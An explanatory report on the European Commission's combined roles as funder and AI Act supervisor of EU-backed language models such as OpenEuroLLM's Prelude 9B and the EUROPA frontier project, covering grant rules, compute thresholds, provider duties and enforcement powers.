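# The European Commission as funder and supervisor of public language models

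## What are the Commission's two roles, and why does their combination matter?

In early December 2026 OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, released its first language model, Prelude 9B. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The European Union paid part of the cost of Prelude 9B through a grant from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the deployment of digital technology. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs that programme. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against organisations that put such models on the market. It therefore supervises a model it helped to finance.

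Prelude has nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by the standards of late 2026. According to *Prelude 9B*, the OpenEuroLLM consortium's announcement, the model was trained on about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 1,024 processors of Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. The training text covers 35 languages, although English, mathematics and computer code make up 80 per cent of it. Anyone may download, use and alter the model free of charge. It can only continue a text, and the consortium warns against using it as a chatbot before further training and safety work. A further-trained version is due within weeks.

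Both of the Commission's roles are visible in the release. At the foot of the announcement, the consortium acknowledges the grant and adds that it is solely responsible for the contents, which do not necessarily reflect the opinion of the EU. This disclaimer is routine for EU-funded projects and concerns the published text, so it does not determine who is legally responsible for the model. The supervisory role is visible in the model's documentation. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this documentation includes the summary of training data required by the AI Act. If that summary were inadequate, the Commission would be responsible for objecting.

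### The Commission, DG CNECT and the AI Office

The Commission proposes EU legislation, manages most of the EU's budget and oversees how EU law is applied. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead it and make its decisions jointly. Below them, the permanent staff work in departments called directorates-general, which resemble national ministries. Each has its own policy field and is led by a senior official, the director-general. One of these departments, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), handles both digital funding and digital enforcement.

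The AI Office is part of DG CNECT. Unlike many EU bodies with "office" or "agency" in their titles, it has no board or legal personality of its own. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describe it as a "function" of the Commission and provide that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Legally, then, there is no independent AI Office that could disagree with the Commission about a model.

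The Commission openly presents its AI Office as both a regulator and a supporter of innovation, and this combination is deliberate policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* says the office enforces the rules for models and promotes "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI", and some of the office's units work on innovation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes the rules as part of a wider package that includes measures to support AI development.

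### Grants, purchases and ownership

A grant contributes to somebody else's project. The funding body publishes a call with its aims, and applicants propose work. The successful applicants, called beneficiaries, sign an agreement that sets out what they will do and what they may charge to the budget. The EU body that signs the agreement, called the granting authority, checks the work and pays in instalments. It can withhold or recover money if the beneficiaries do not deliver, but they own the results.

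With OpenEuroLLM, the Commission has not bought a model and holds no stake in one. A buyer specifies what it wants, pays a price and receives it. Ownership goes further, because an owner of a model, or of shares in the company behind it, can decide what happens to the model and may profit from a sale.

The AI Act imposes its duties on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The definition expressly includes public authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when one entity builds a model for another and the second places it on the market, the second is the provider. If the Commission ordered a model from a contractor and released it under its own name, it would therefore be the provider and would have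 to supervise itself.

According to the same overview, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. OpenEuroLLM has 20 members. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) names Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague as coordinator and the company AMD Silo AI as co-lead. In either case, legal responsibility for Prelude lies outside the Commission, and the grant does not change that.

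The Commission has a stake in the result of the project it funds. Sedlák, in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, puts the project's budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, most of it from subsidies. OpenEuroLLM (2025) also announced an allocation of more than 10 million processor hours on four European supercomputers, which it tied to the EU's plan for technological and economic sovereignty. A funder with such a plan wants the project to succeed and wants to be able to say that it did.

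### What the AI Act requires, and who enforces it

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are products, such as a tool that sorts job applications. General-purpose AI models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers build them into many such products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples (Marcelin, 2026).

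"A wide range" is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common estimate, which multiplies a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, gives about 5.4 × 10²³ for Prelude, roughly five times the threshold. The legal definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude as a research foundation, but that exclusion is unlikely to apply once anyone can download a model.

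Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Prelude probably meets those conditions, since it has an open licence and public parameters. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Prelude's training used about 5 per cent of that.

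National authorities handle most enforcement of the rules for AI systems, but only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The duties for these models date from August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026. If the Commission has an awkward history with a provider, no other authority can take over the case.

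Some of these duties leave room for judgement. The summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed", according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and two honest officials could disagree about whether a given summary is. Deciding which models the rules cover also takes judgement. The European Commission explains in a footnote to the guidelines that it changed the 10²³ threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier list of reference models had included several below that figure that academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained purely for research, and it came to see these as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This reasoning is sensible and doesn't suggest that the Commission wanted to spare funded projects, and Prelude is above the threshold anyway. But the Commission both set the threshold and gives grants to academic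 groups that train models.

### Conflicts of roles and conflicts of interest

A conflict of roles exists when one institution has two duties that can call for different decisions. As a funder, the Commission must spend the EU's money well and has good reason to want its projects to succeed. As a supervisor, it must hold all providers to the same standard, including those whose success it has promised to the public. The two duties are usually compatible, since a good project also obeys the law. They conflict when a funded model may be breaking the law and a strict decision would damage the programme that paid for it.

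A personal conflict of interest is a different problem. An official in the AI Office might own shares in one of the consortium's companies or be married to one of its managers. The conflict then comes from the official's private life, and the remedies are familiar. The official declares the interest, sells the shares or hands the file to a colleague. Handing over the file works because the colleague has no such ties to the company.

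Handing the file to a colleague does not resolve a conflict of roles, because the colleague works for the same institution, which still has the same programme to defend. The two duties would remain even if every official in the AI Office had perfect integrity and no investments. Pointing out a conflict of roles is therefore not an accusation of misconduct.

The line between personal and institutional interests can blur. An official who helped choose OpenEuroLLM for funding and later moves to a post in enforcement has no money at stake, but may well feel some attachment to the choice. Assigning a different official would help, as it does when an official owns shares, even though the attachment came from official work rather than private life. Most existing safeguards were written for family ties, finances and outside jobs. They are poorly suited to interests that officials acquire by doing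 their jobs properly, and they barely address interests that belong to the institution as a whole.

### Two starting positions

One view is that nobody should judge what they have paid for, which extends to sponsors the old legal maxim that no one may be a judge in their own cause. The Commission would not strictly be a party to a case against OpenEuroLLM, but it chose the project and presents such projects as steps towards European sovereignty. The consortium promises "compliant" models on its home page, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. A finding that Prelude broke the AI Act would also mean that public money had failed to produce what the project promised.

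People who hold this view do not need to show that any official has been lenient. Companies that financed their own models face the same supervisor and may reasonably wonder whether it treats a funded rival more leniently. The funded provider worries that the Commission will be harsh with it in order to look fair. These doubts matter because much supervision depends on cooperation, and a company that distrusts the Commission will be less frank with it. For the most advanced models, the European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

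The opposing view is that the two roles are compatible. States pay for schools and hospitals and also inspect them, and few people conclude that the inspections are worthless. The AI Act itself aims both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so legislators presumably thought the two aims compatible. The Commission owns none of the models and earns nothing if one of them wins customers. Combining the roles may even help, since people who follow a funded project closely learn how developers build models, and a supervisor needs that knowledge. A funder also has reason to insist on compliance early, to avoid an embarrassing breach.

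Open release adds some protection, because outsiders can study Prelude's code, training logs and much of its data without asking the Commission. But GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) notes that the data from the last phase of training is still in preparation, so nobody can yet reconstruct the whole run from the published material.

Each view is too strong if taken literally. If an institution could not judge anything it had paid for, a granting authority could not check its own grants, which is a large part of its job. The point about ownership is correct, but it addresses only the suspicion of financial gain, and institutions also care about their reputations and budgets. The comparison with schools and hospitals is weaker than it looks, because in many countries the inspectors are partly separate from the officials who provide the funding. The degree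 of separation between the two roles and the amount of discretion the supervisor has matter more than the fact that one institution holds both.

The Commission has little room to favour Prelude when supervising it, because few duties apply to the model and the consortium has published most of what a supervisor would want to see. A funded model above the 10²⁵ threshold would be a harder case. The AI Office would have to judge whether the provider had dealt adequately with serious risks, and a strict judgement could take a flagship European project off the market.

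## Which language models has the Commission paid for, and how?

The Commission supports language models with money and with computing time on publicly funded supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM receives both. EUROPA, a consortium that won a Commission competition in June 2026, will receive computing time to train a model roughly 55 times the size of Prelude 9B. EUROPA could therefore produce a funded model above the 10²⁵ threshold, which would be a harder case for a supervisor.

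### How OpenEuroLLM won its grant

Digital Europe grants start from a work programme, in which the Commission lists the topics it will fund over a given period. It adopted the programme for 2023 and 2024 in December 2023, and two months later it published the call that led to OpenEuroLLM. The call document, the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), offered €54 million for four topics, including €25 million for an open-source European foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to their own purposes. The model had to cover all official EU languages and serve smaller companies in particular. The Commission gave European sovereignty as one reason for funding it.

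The money comes from Specific Objective 2 of Digital Europe, which covers AI, cloud computing and data. The Commission is the granting authority and funds the consortium directly, without a separate agency. DG CNECT manages the call through its programme implementation unit, R.5, and ran the information day for applicants in March 2024 (European Commission, 2024).

Applicants had until 29 May 2024 to submit proposals, each from at least four independent organisations in three countries. An evaluation committee gave each proposal up to five points each for relevance, implementation and impact. To pass, a proposal needed at least three points on every criterion and ten in total. Relevance covered how well a proposal contributed to the EU's long-term policy objectives, so applicants could gain points by fitting the Commission's strategy. Under the rules, independent outside experts either make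 up the committee or assist it, so officials can also take part. The experts cannot commit money. After the scoring, the Commission checks the applicants' finances and legal status, negotiates changes to the plan and signs the agreement.

The Commission also let companies controlled from outside the EU take part only if they guaranteed that their participation would not harm the EU's security or strategic autonomy. This rule matters for OpenEuroLLM because its co-lead, AMD Silo AI, belongs to the American chipmaker AMD.

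Work on OpenEuroLLM began on 1 February 2025, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM transparent and strong AI for Europe*. Two days later the Commission gave the project a STEP Seal, the first for a Digital Europe project, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission awards STEP label to multilingual artificial intelligence project for Europe* (2025). STEP, the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, directs money from 11 EU programmes to technologies that the EU considers strategic. The Seal is awarded to projects that met the quality requirements of their calls for proposals. These projects are listed on the STEP portal and tagged on a second portal for investors, according to AIwire (2025), which reprinted the Commission's announcement. The consortium had barely started work, so the Commission was endorsing its proposal and could not have taken any model into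 account.

### The budget and the instalments

According to AIwire, OpenEuroLLM costs €37.4 million in total, of which Digital Europe contributes €20.6 million. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, a Commission project page, gives the EU contribution as €20.65 million, which is about 55 per cent of the total. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* and Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models* wrongly credit the Commission with the whole €37.4 million.

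That 55 per cent share fits the funding rates in the call. The Commission reimburses 50 per cent of eligible costs for most participants and 75 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. If every partner receives its full rate, smaller companies account for about a fifth of the costs. The partners must find the remaining €16.75 million elsewhere, and they may not charge the same costs to a second EU grant.

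The grant reimburses actual costs and may not produce a profit. The Commission normally advances 80 per cent of a grant at the start, which would be about €16.5 million here. It makes one or more interim payments after the consortium reports its spending, and calculates the final amount when the project ends. If it has already paid more than that, the coordinator must return the difference. The Commission can also reduce the grant for poor work or a breach of the agreement. Since most of the money goes out early, the Commission can put financial pressure on a failing project mainly by threatening to reclaim money rather than withhold it.

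The consortium must also deliver agreed results, called deliverables, to the Commission. According to OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*, the first models and an initial dataset were due on 31 July 2026. Prelude, the first official model, came out about four months later. The consortium may still have met the deadline, because by March 2026 it had released small reference models with two billion parameters. The final models are due on 31 January 2028, when the three-year project ends. A training report with the details needed for regulatory compliance is due the same day, more than a year after Prelude's release.

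### What the grant has produced so far

The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform lists 19 participants in nine countries, one participant fewer than the consortium counts. They include universities in Prague, Oslo and Turku, the French company LightOn and the research arm of the German company Aleph Alpha. Another participant and beneficiary of the grant is Cineca, the Italian computing centre that runs Leonardo, the machine used to train Prelude.

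On the project's website, Cornelißen describes Prelude as experimental and gives its exact size as 9.095 billion parameters. The model covers 36 languages according to the page, or 35 according to the release announcement. Training ran on 256 of Leonardo's nodes, the individual computers in the machine. The design closely follows Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the consortium built its own tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) for European languages. Prelude can take in about 256,000 tokens at once.

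Prelude's licence, Apache 2.0, permits commercial use anywhere in the world. Because of security concerns, the Commission had envisaged a much narrower arrangement in the call, with a European entity licensing the model to European actors that met certain conditions.

According to Cornelißen, Prelude has no refusal behaviour, so it will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Its knowledge stops at the end of 2025, it works best in widely used languages, and its fluent output may be wrong. In the consortium's own tests, it ranks among the strongest of the open models compared on multilingual benchmarks. On English benchmarks, it roughly matches other fully open models of its size. These scores matter to the funder because the call measures success partly by the number of official languages in which the model obtains high or state-of-the-art results.

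The next model will have 32 billion parameters. Training it on the same ten trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than three times Prelude's total but about a fifth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

### Computing time as funding

Free time on a supercomputer is a subsidy because it spares a developer one of the largest costs of training a model. In Europe, most of this help comes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal and funding entity that brings together the EU and participating countries (EuroHPC JU, 2026). By February 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers, and a Council regulation had recently extended its mandate to AI gigafactories, a planned class of very large AI computing sites.

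EuroHPC is legally separate from the Commission. The Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board, where it shares decisions with the participating countries, which also share the costs. EuroHPC and six countries are funding LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer planned for Finland, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*.

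EuroHPC can also award grants itself. FFplus (2024), a scheme for smaller companies, acknowledges a grant from the EuroHPC joint undertaking, which it says receives support from Digital Europe. Projects funded by the same programme can therefore have different granting authorities. OpenEuroLLM and FFplus both draw on Digital Europe, but DG CNECT manages the call behind OpenEuroLLM's grant, while EuroHPC awarded the FFplus grant.

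OpenEuroLLM has computing time on four EuroHPC machines for the rest of the project, but it may not be enough. Hajič warned in the project's March 2026 progress report that finding enough computing power for the final models remained a significant challenge. The consortium will probably have to ask public bodies for more support while the Commission supervises Prelude.

### Horizon Europe, AI-BOOST and the smaller awards

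Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has supported work related to OpenEuroLLM but does not finance its grant. In the call, the Commission told applicants to build on related projects under Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, including HPLT and TrustLLM, but did not specify which programme had paid for each. HPLT supplied some of Prelude's training text and helped produce the small reference models, so Prelude benefited from earlier EU funding as well as its own grant. OpenEuroLLM also created a synthetic dataset (text generated by models) with EuroLLM, another European model project, which was not among the Commission's examples.

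Horizon Europe money probably also passes through AI-BOOST, a project that runs AI competitions. It began in September 2023, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, and the Commission describes it as EU-funded. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital funding, lists a 2023 Horizon Europe call for a project to run "grand challenges" in AI. The subject and date match AI-BOOST closely, so that call very probably funded it. Ideal-ist also lists a 2024 Horizon Europe call for large AI models, in which applicants were expected to set aside work and resources for the competition.

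AI-BOOST's first competition for language models was the Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened in November 2023. According to the website of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, four start-ups shared €1 million and eight million computing hours on LUMI and Leonardo. CORDIS lists five teams. Each winner had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. ANSA's *EU awards four innovative European AI startups* (2024) dates the awards to 26 June 2024 and reports that the winners could either release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A start-up could therefore keep its model private, an option the OpenEuroLLM call did not offer.

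LLMs4EU is a Digital Europe project linked to the Alliance for Language Technologies, a group of member states that is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM. It mainly collects language data and adapts existing models to particular languages and industries. The Commission offered €20 million for this work in the February 2024 call and offered the sum again in July. Both call documents are titled *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024). DG CNECT managed both calls, and the EU covers half of the eligible costs.

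### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

The Commission and EuroHPC launched a much more ambitious competition on 13 February 2026, again through AI-BOOST. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) invited proposals for a "frontier" model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks and be equivalent in scale to at least 400 billion parameters. The single winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year.

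A private company had to lead each bid for the Frontier AI grand challenge, and industrial applicants had to be based in the EU and under EU control. They also needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A consortium led by a university, like OpenEuroLLM, could not have entered under that leadership.

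On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission promised an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Before the consortium had trained the model, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said publicly that the project would show "we can match the best while staying true to our values".

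The other members are two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. The members plan to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). Domyn, which sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, had already built models with up to 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August 2026, roughly 90 per cent of it debt, to expand a supercomputer that it built with Nvidia. Public computing time is therefore helping a company whose owners and lenders stand to gain if the model succeeds.

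The announcements do not include a monetary value for the award, but a rough upper estimate is possible. If all 12 EuroHPC machines had cost as much as LUMI-AI and lasted five years, the purchase cost of 2.5 per cent of their capacity for one year would be about €23 million, excluding electricity and staff. Most of the machines were cheaper, so the award is probably worth less. It may cost the public about as much as the OpenEuroLLM grant, or less, even though the planned model is far larger.

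Whether EUROPA crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations depends on its design and the amount of training text as well as its size. The Commission encouraged applicants to use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of a model's parameters are active for each token. The usual estimate of training operations counts only the active parameters. Domyn trained a small model, Domyn Edge, on 13 trillion tokens in 2026. If EUROPA used the same amount of text, it would cross the threshold with about 128 billion active parameters. A conventional 500-billion-parameter model would reach almost four times the threshold, while a mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters would stay below half of it. The consortium's design choices will therefore affect how strictly the Commission has to supervise the model.

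### What the calls require about the AI Act

The Commission published the OpenEuroLLM call before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it required applicants to pay attention to performance, transparency and security, with appropriate tests, "in compliance with the future AI Act". It also required every project to follow existing EU law and made validating the model's safety a measure of success.

Different people check these promises at different stages. Before the Commission signs a grant, an ethics review covers human oversight, fairness and transparency. The experts who score the proposal assess robustness, here meaning that the AI system will reliably avoid causing unintentional harm. They can examine only a plan, because the model does not exist yet. Once work begins, the Commission, as granting authority, judges whether the results satisfy the agreement, and the amount the consortium receives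 depends on this judgement. The AI Office decides whether the provider has met its duties under the Act.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge has a more demanding condition. According to Cineca, it requires "full alignment" with the AI Act and open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes compliance as a commitment participants must make. In their launch announcements, neither the Commission nor EuroHPC named anyone to verify compliance.

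The condition adds little to EUROPA's legal duties, since every provider must obey the Act whether or not it receives an award. It might give the funders grounds to withdraw computing time if the consortium ignored the rules. But the funders would first need to decide what full alignment means for an unfinished model. The Commission is the authority on that question for general-purpose models.

The table lists the main awards. AI-BOOST ran the two competitions, which were not ordinary grant calls, so for these the last column names the bodies behind the award.

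| Project | Programme | Amount | Granting authority or awarding bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Digital Europe | €20.65 million of a €37.4 million budget, plus EuroHPC computing time | Commission (DG CNECT) for the grant; EuroHPC for computing time |
| LLMs4EU | Digital Europe | Up to €20 million, at half of eligible costs | Commission (DG CNECT) |
| Large AI Grand Challenge, 2024 | AI-BOOST, very probably Horizon Europe | €1 million and 8 million computing hours, shared by the winners | Commission and AI-BOOST, with EuroHPC machines |
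| EUROPA (Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026) | AI-BOOST and EuroHPC | Up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC capacity for one year | Commission chose the winner; EuroHPC provides computing time |

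## What can the AI Office require of a model the Union paid for?

The AI Office can require the same of Prelude 9B as of a privately financed model of the same size and openness. The AI Act neither exempts models built partly with public money nor gives them extra duties. Prelude's provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission can enforce both duties with fines. Enforcement is largely the Commission's choice, because at almost every stage of supervision the Act allows it to act but does not require it to.

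### Why Prelude falls under the Act

The usual estimate of a model's training counts six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. For Prelude's 9.095 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × (9.095 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

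That is about five and a half times the Commission's 10²³ guideline for general-purpose models and one eighteenth of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The formula leaves out the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, which Recital 111 includes in the total. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the Act's interpretation. For a model this small, it is implausible that this extra work would multiply the figure by 18.

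The Commission sets the 10²³ guideline and can also amend the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, according to its FAQ on the Act. It can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its autonomy or its use of tools. Prelude is a poor candidate for designation because it can only continue a text.

The Act's requirements do not depend on where a developer's money comes from. The scope clause, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers all providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. To avoid the Act, a publicly funded consortium would have to rely on its exclusions for research.

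Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Prelude hardly fits this exclusion, because its licence permits commercial use, several partners are companies, and the Commission had called for a model that would serve smaller businesses. Article 2(8) and the exception in the definition of a general-purpose model cover only research and testing before a model reaches the market, so neither applies to Prelude now that it is public.

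The consortium would do better to argue that it never entered a market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A university that posts its research results online can plausibly deny that this is commercial. Recital 109 supports this argument, since it excuses people who develop models for scientific research and only encourages them to comply voluntarily.

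Recital 97 of the Act, however, lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, and companies such as AMD Silo AI and LightOn helped to build this model and may use it in their businesses. The Act very probably applies, and the consortium has acted as if it does by publishing the summary of training data. A purely academic group that released a model under a research-only licence would have a much stronger case for exclusion. The Commission would be the first to rule on that case, even if it had paid for the research.

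### The duties that remain

Prelude's provider must have a copyright policy for finding and respecting any reservations that authors and publishers make against text and data mining of their works. It must also summarise the training content using the AI Office's template and cooperate with the Commission when the Commission exercises its powers.

Under the open-source exemption, the provider does not have to supply the technical documentation or the information package for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must let others use, modify and share the model freely, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The duty to appoint an EU representative applies only to providers based outside the EU. The heavier duties for models with systemic risk also do not apply.

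OpenEuroLLM will still produce some of the documentation that the Act excuses it from, because its grant deliverables include a training report for regulatory compliance. In this respect the Commission can demand more as a funder than as a supervisor.

EUROPA might not qualify for the same open-source exemption, which does not cover models that present systemic risk. A EUROPA model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the full set of duties even if anyone could download it.

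Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Prelude came onto the market in December 2026, so its provider had to comply from the first day.

### From monitoring to fines

Under Article 88, the Commission must entrust the supervision of model providers to the AI Office. The articles that follow let the Commission decide how much to supervise, but they impose some conditions when it acts. The AI Board in the table is made up of member-state representatives.

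| Step | Must the Commission act? | What it must do if it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | No, it may monitor | Nothing specific |
| Complaint (Article 89) | The Act sets no duty to open a case | Hear the complainant before closing proceedings that began with the complaint |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | No, it may use its powers | Inform the AI Board |
| Request for information (Article 91) | No | State the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
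| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | No | Consult the AI Board first and give reasons for requesting access |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | No | Request only what is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | No | Hear the provider first and keep the fine proportionate |

**Monitoring and complaints.** Article 89 lets the AI Office "take the necessary actions" to monitor providers (RGPD, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*). It also gives downstream providers, companies that build a model into their own AI systems, the right to complain. A complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The Commission opened a complaint form just before its powers took effect (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

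Other people have no equivalent right. A novelist who suspected that Prelude was trained on her books against her wishes could write to the AI Office but not use this channel. The general form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is for complaints about AI systems and does not cover the duties of model providers.

It is less clear whether rival developers can use the channel, and they are the most likely to suspect favouritism towards a funded model. The Act defines downstream providers to include companies that build products on their own models, so a competitor with its own chatbot might qualify. The European Commission describes the channel more narrowly, as open to companies that have integrated another provider's model. On that reading, a competitor would first have to build something on Prelude.

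The scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. Prelude is unlikely to prompt an alert. A EUROPA model near the 10²⁵ threshold could, for example if the panel doubted the consortium's estimate of the number of operations used to train it.

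**Requests for information.** *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request documents or information from a provider and requires the provider to supply them. The scientific panel can propose a request, but the Commission may decline to send it. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before a request is sent.

Because Prelude's provider need not keep the usual technical documentation, the Commission would depend mainly on its power to request any additional information needed to assess compliance. It could ask which copyright reservations the consortium respected when it collected text, or what the data from the last training phase contain. The provider would answer in writing. The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the Commission cannot interview people or inspect premises when it supervises model providers, although it can under the EU's laws on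 digital markets and online platforms. A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk. Only the first ground could justify a formal evaluation of Prelude.

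Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Its evaluators can get as much access as the provider's own staff, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logs that would record what they do. Most of this would be unnecessary for Prelude, because anyone can download the model, its code and its intermediate versions. AI Office staff could check, without telling the consortium, whether it reproduces copyrighted books. The power to demand access matters far more for a model that a provider keeps on its own servers.

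**Corrective measures.** The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" for these measures, but a provider that ignores a request can be fined. For Prelude, the most likely request would be for a better summary or a changed copyright policy. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

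Withdrawing an open model would accomplish little once people have downloaded it. OpenEuroLLM could remove Prelude from its pages, but it could not retrieve the copies on other people's computers. Cornelißen found that third parties had already published derivatives of Prelude a day after its release. To be effective, the Commission would have to act before publication. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures that keep a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Such an order against Prelude is hard to imagine, but less so against a frontier model whose weights the developer intends to release permanently.

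**Fines.** The Commission may fine a provider that has infringed the Act, intentionally or negligently, or has failed to cooperate with a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, with no lower maximum for universities or small companies. If OpenEuroLLM's coordinator were the provider and its turnover were below that level, the maximum would equal almost three quarters of the project's €20.65 million EU grant. A fine for a deficient summary would presumably be much smaller, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

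The implementing regulation also lets the Commission choose whether to open fining proceedings. If it opens them and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision. If it never opens them, it need not adopt any decision, and the public may never learn that it considered a case.

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and if a breach continues, the period starts only when the breach ends. Requests for information and certain other steps restart the period, up to a general limit of ten years. The OpenEuroLLM grant runs until January 2028, so the Commission could wait until the project ends before acting on a defect in Prelude's documentation. It might have innocent reasons to wait, including the low risk the model poses.

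### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus, published in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left these powers over models essentially unchanged but enlarged the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a chat window.

The original Act already allowed the AI Office to supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but national authorities had responsibilities for such systems too. The amended text in RGPD's *Article 75 Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance* gives the AI Office sole competence and extends it to cases in which the model's provider and the system's provider belong to the same corporate group. The exceptions include products under certain EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems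 provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions. The Commission's Omnibus proposal also gave the AI Office supervision of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

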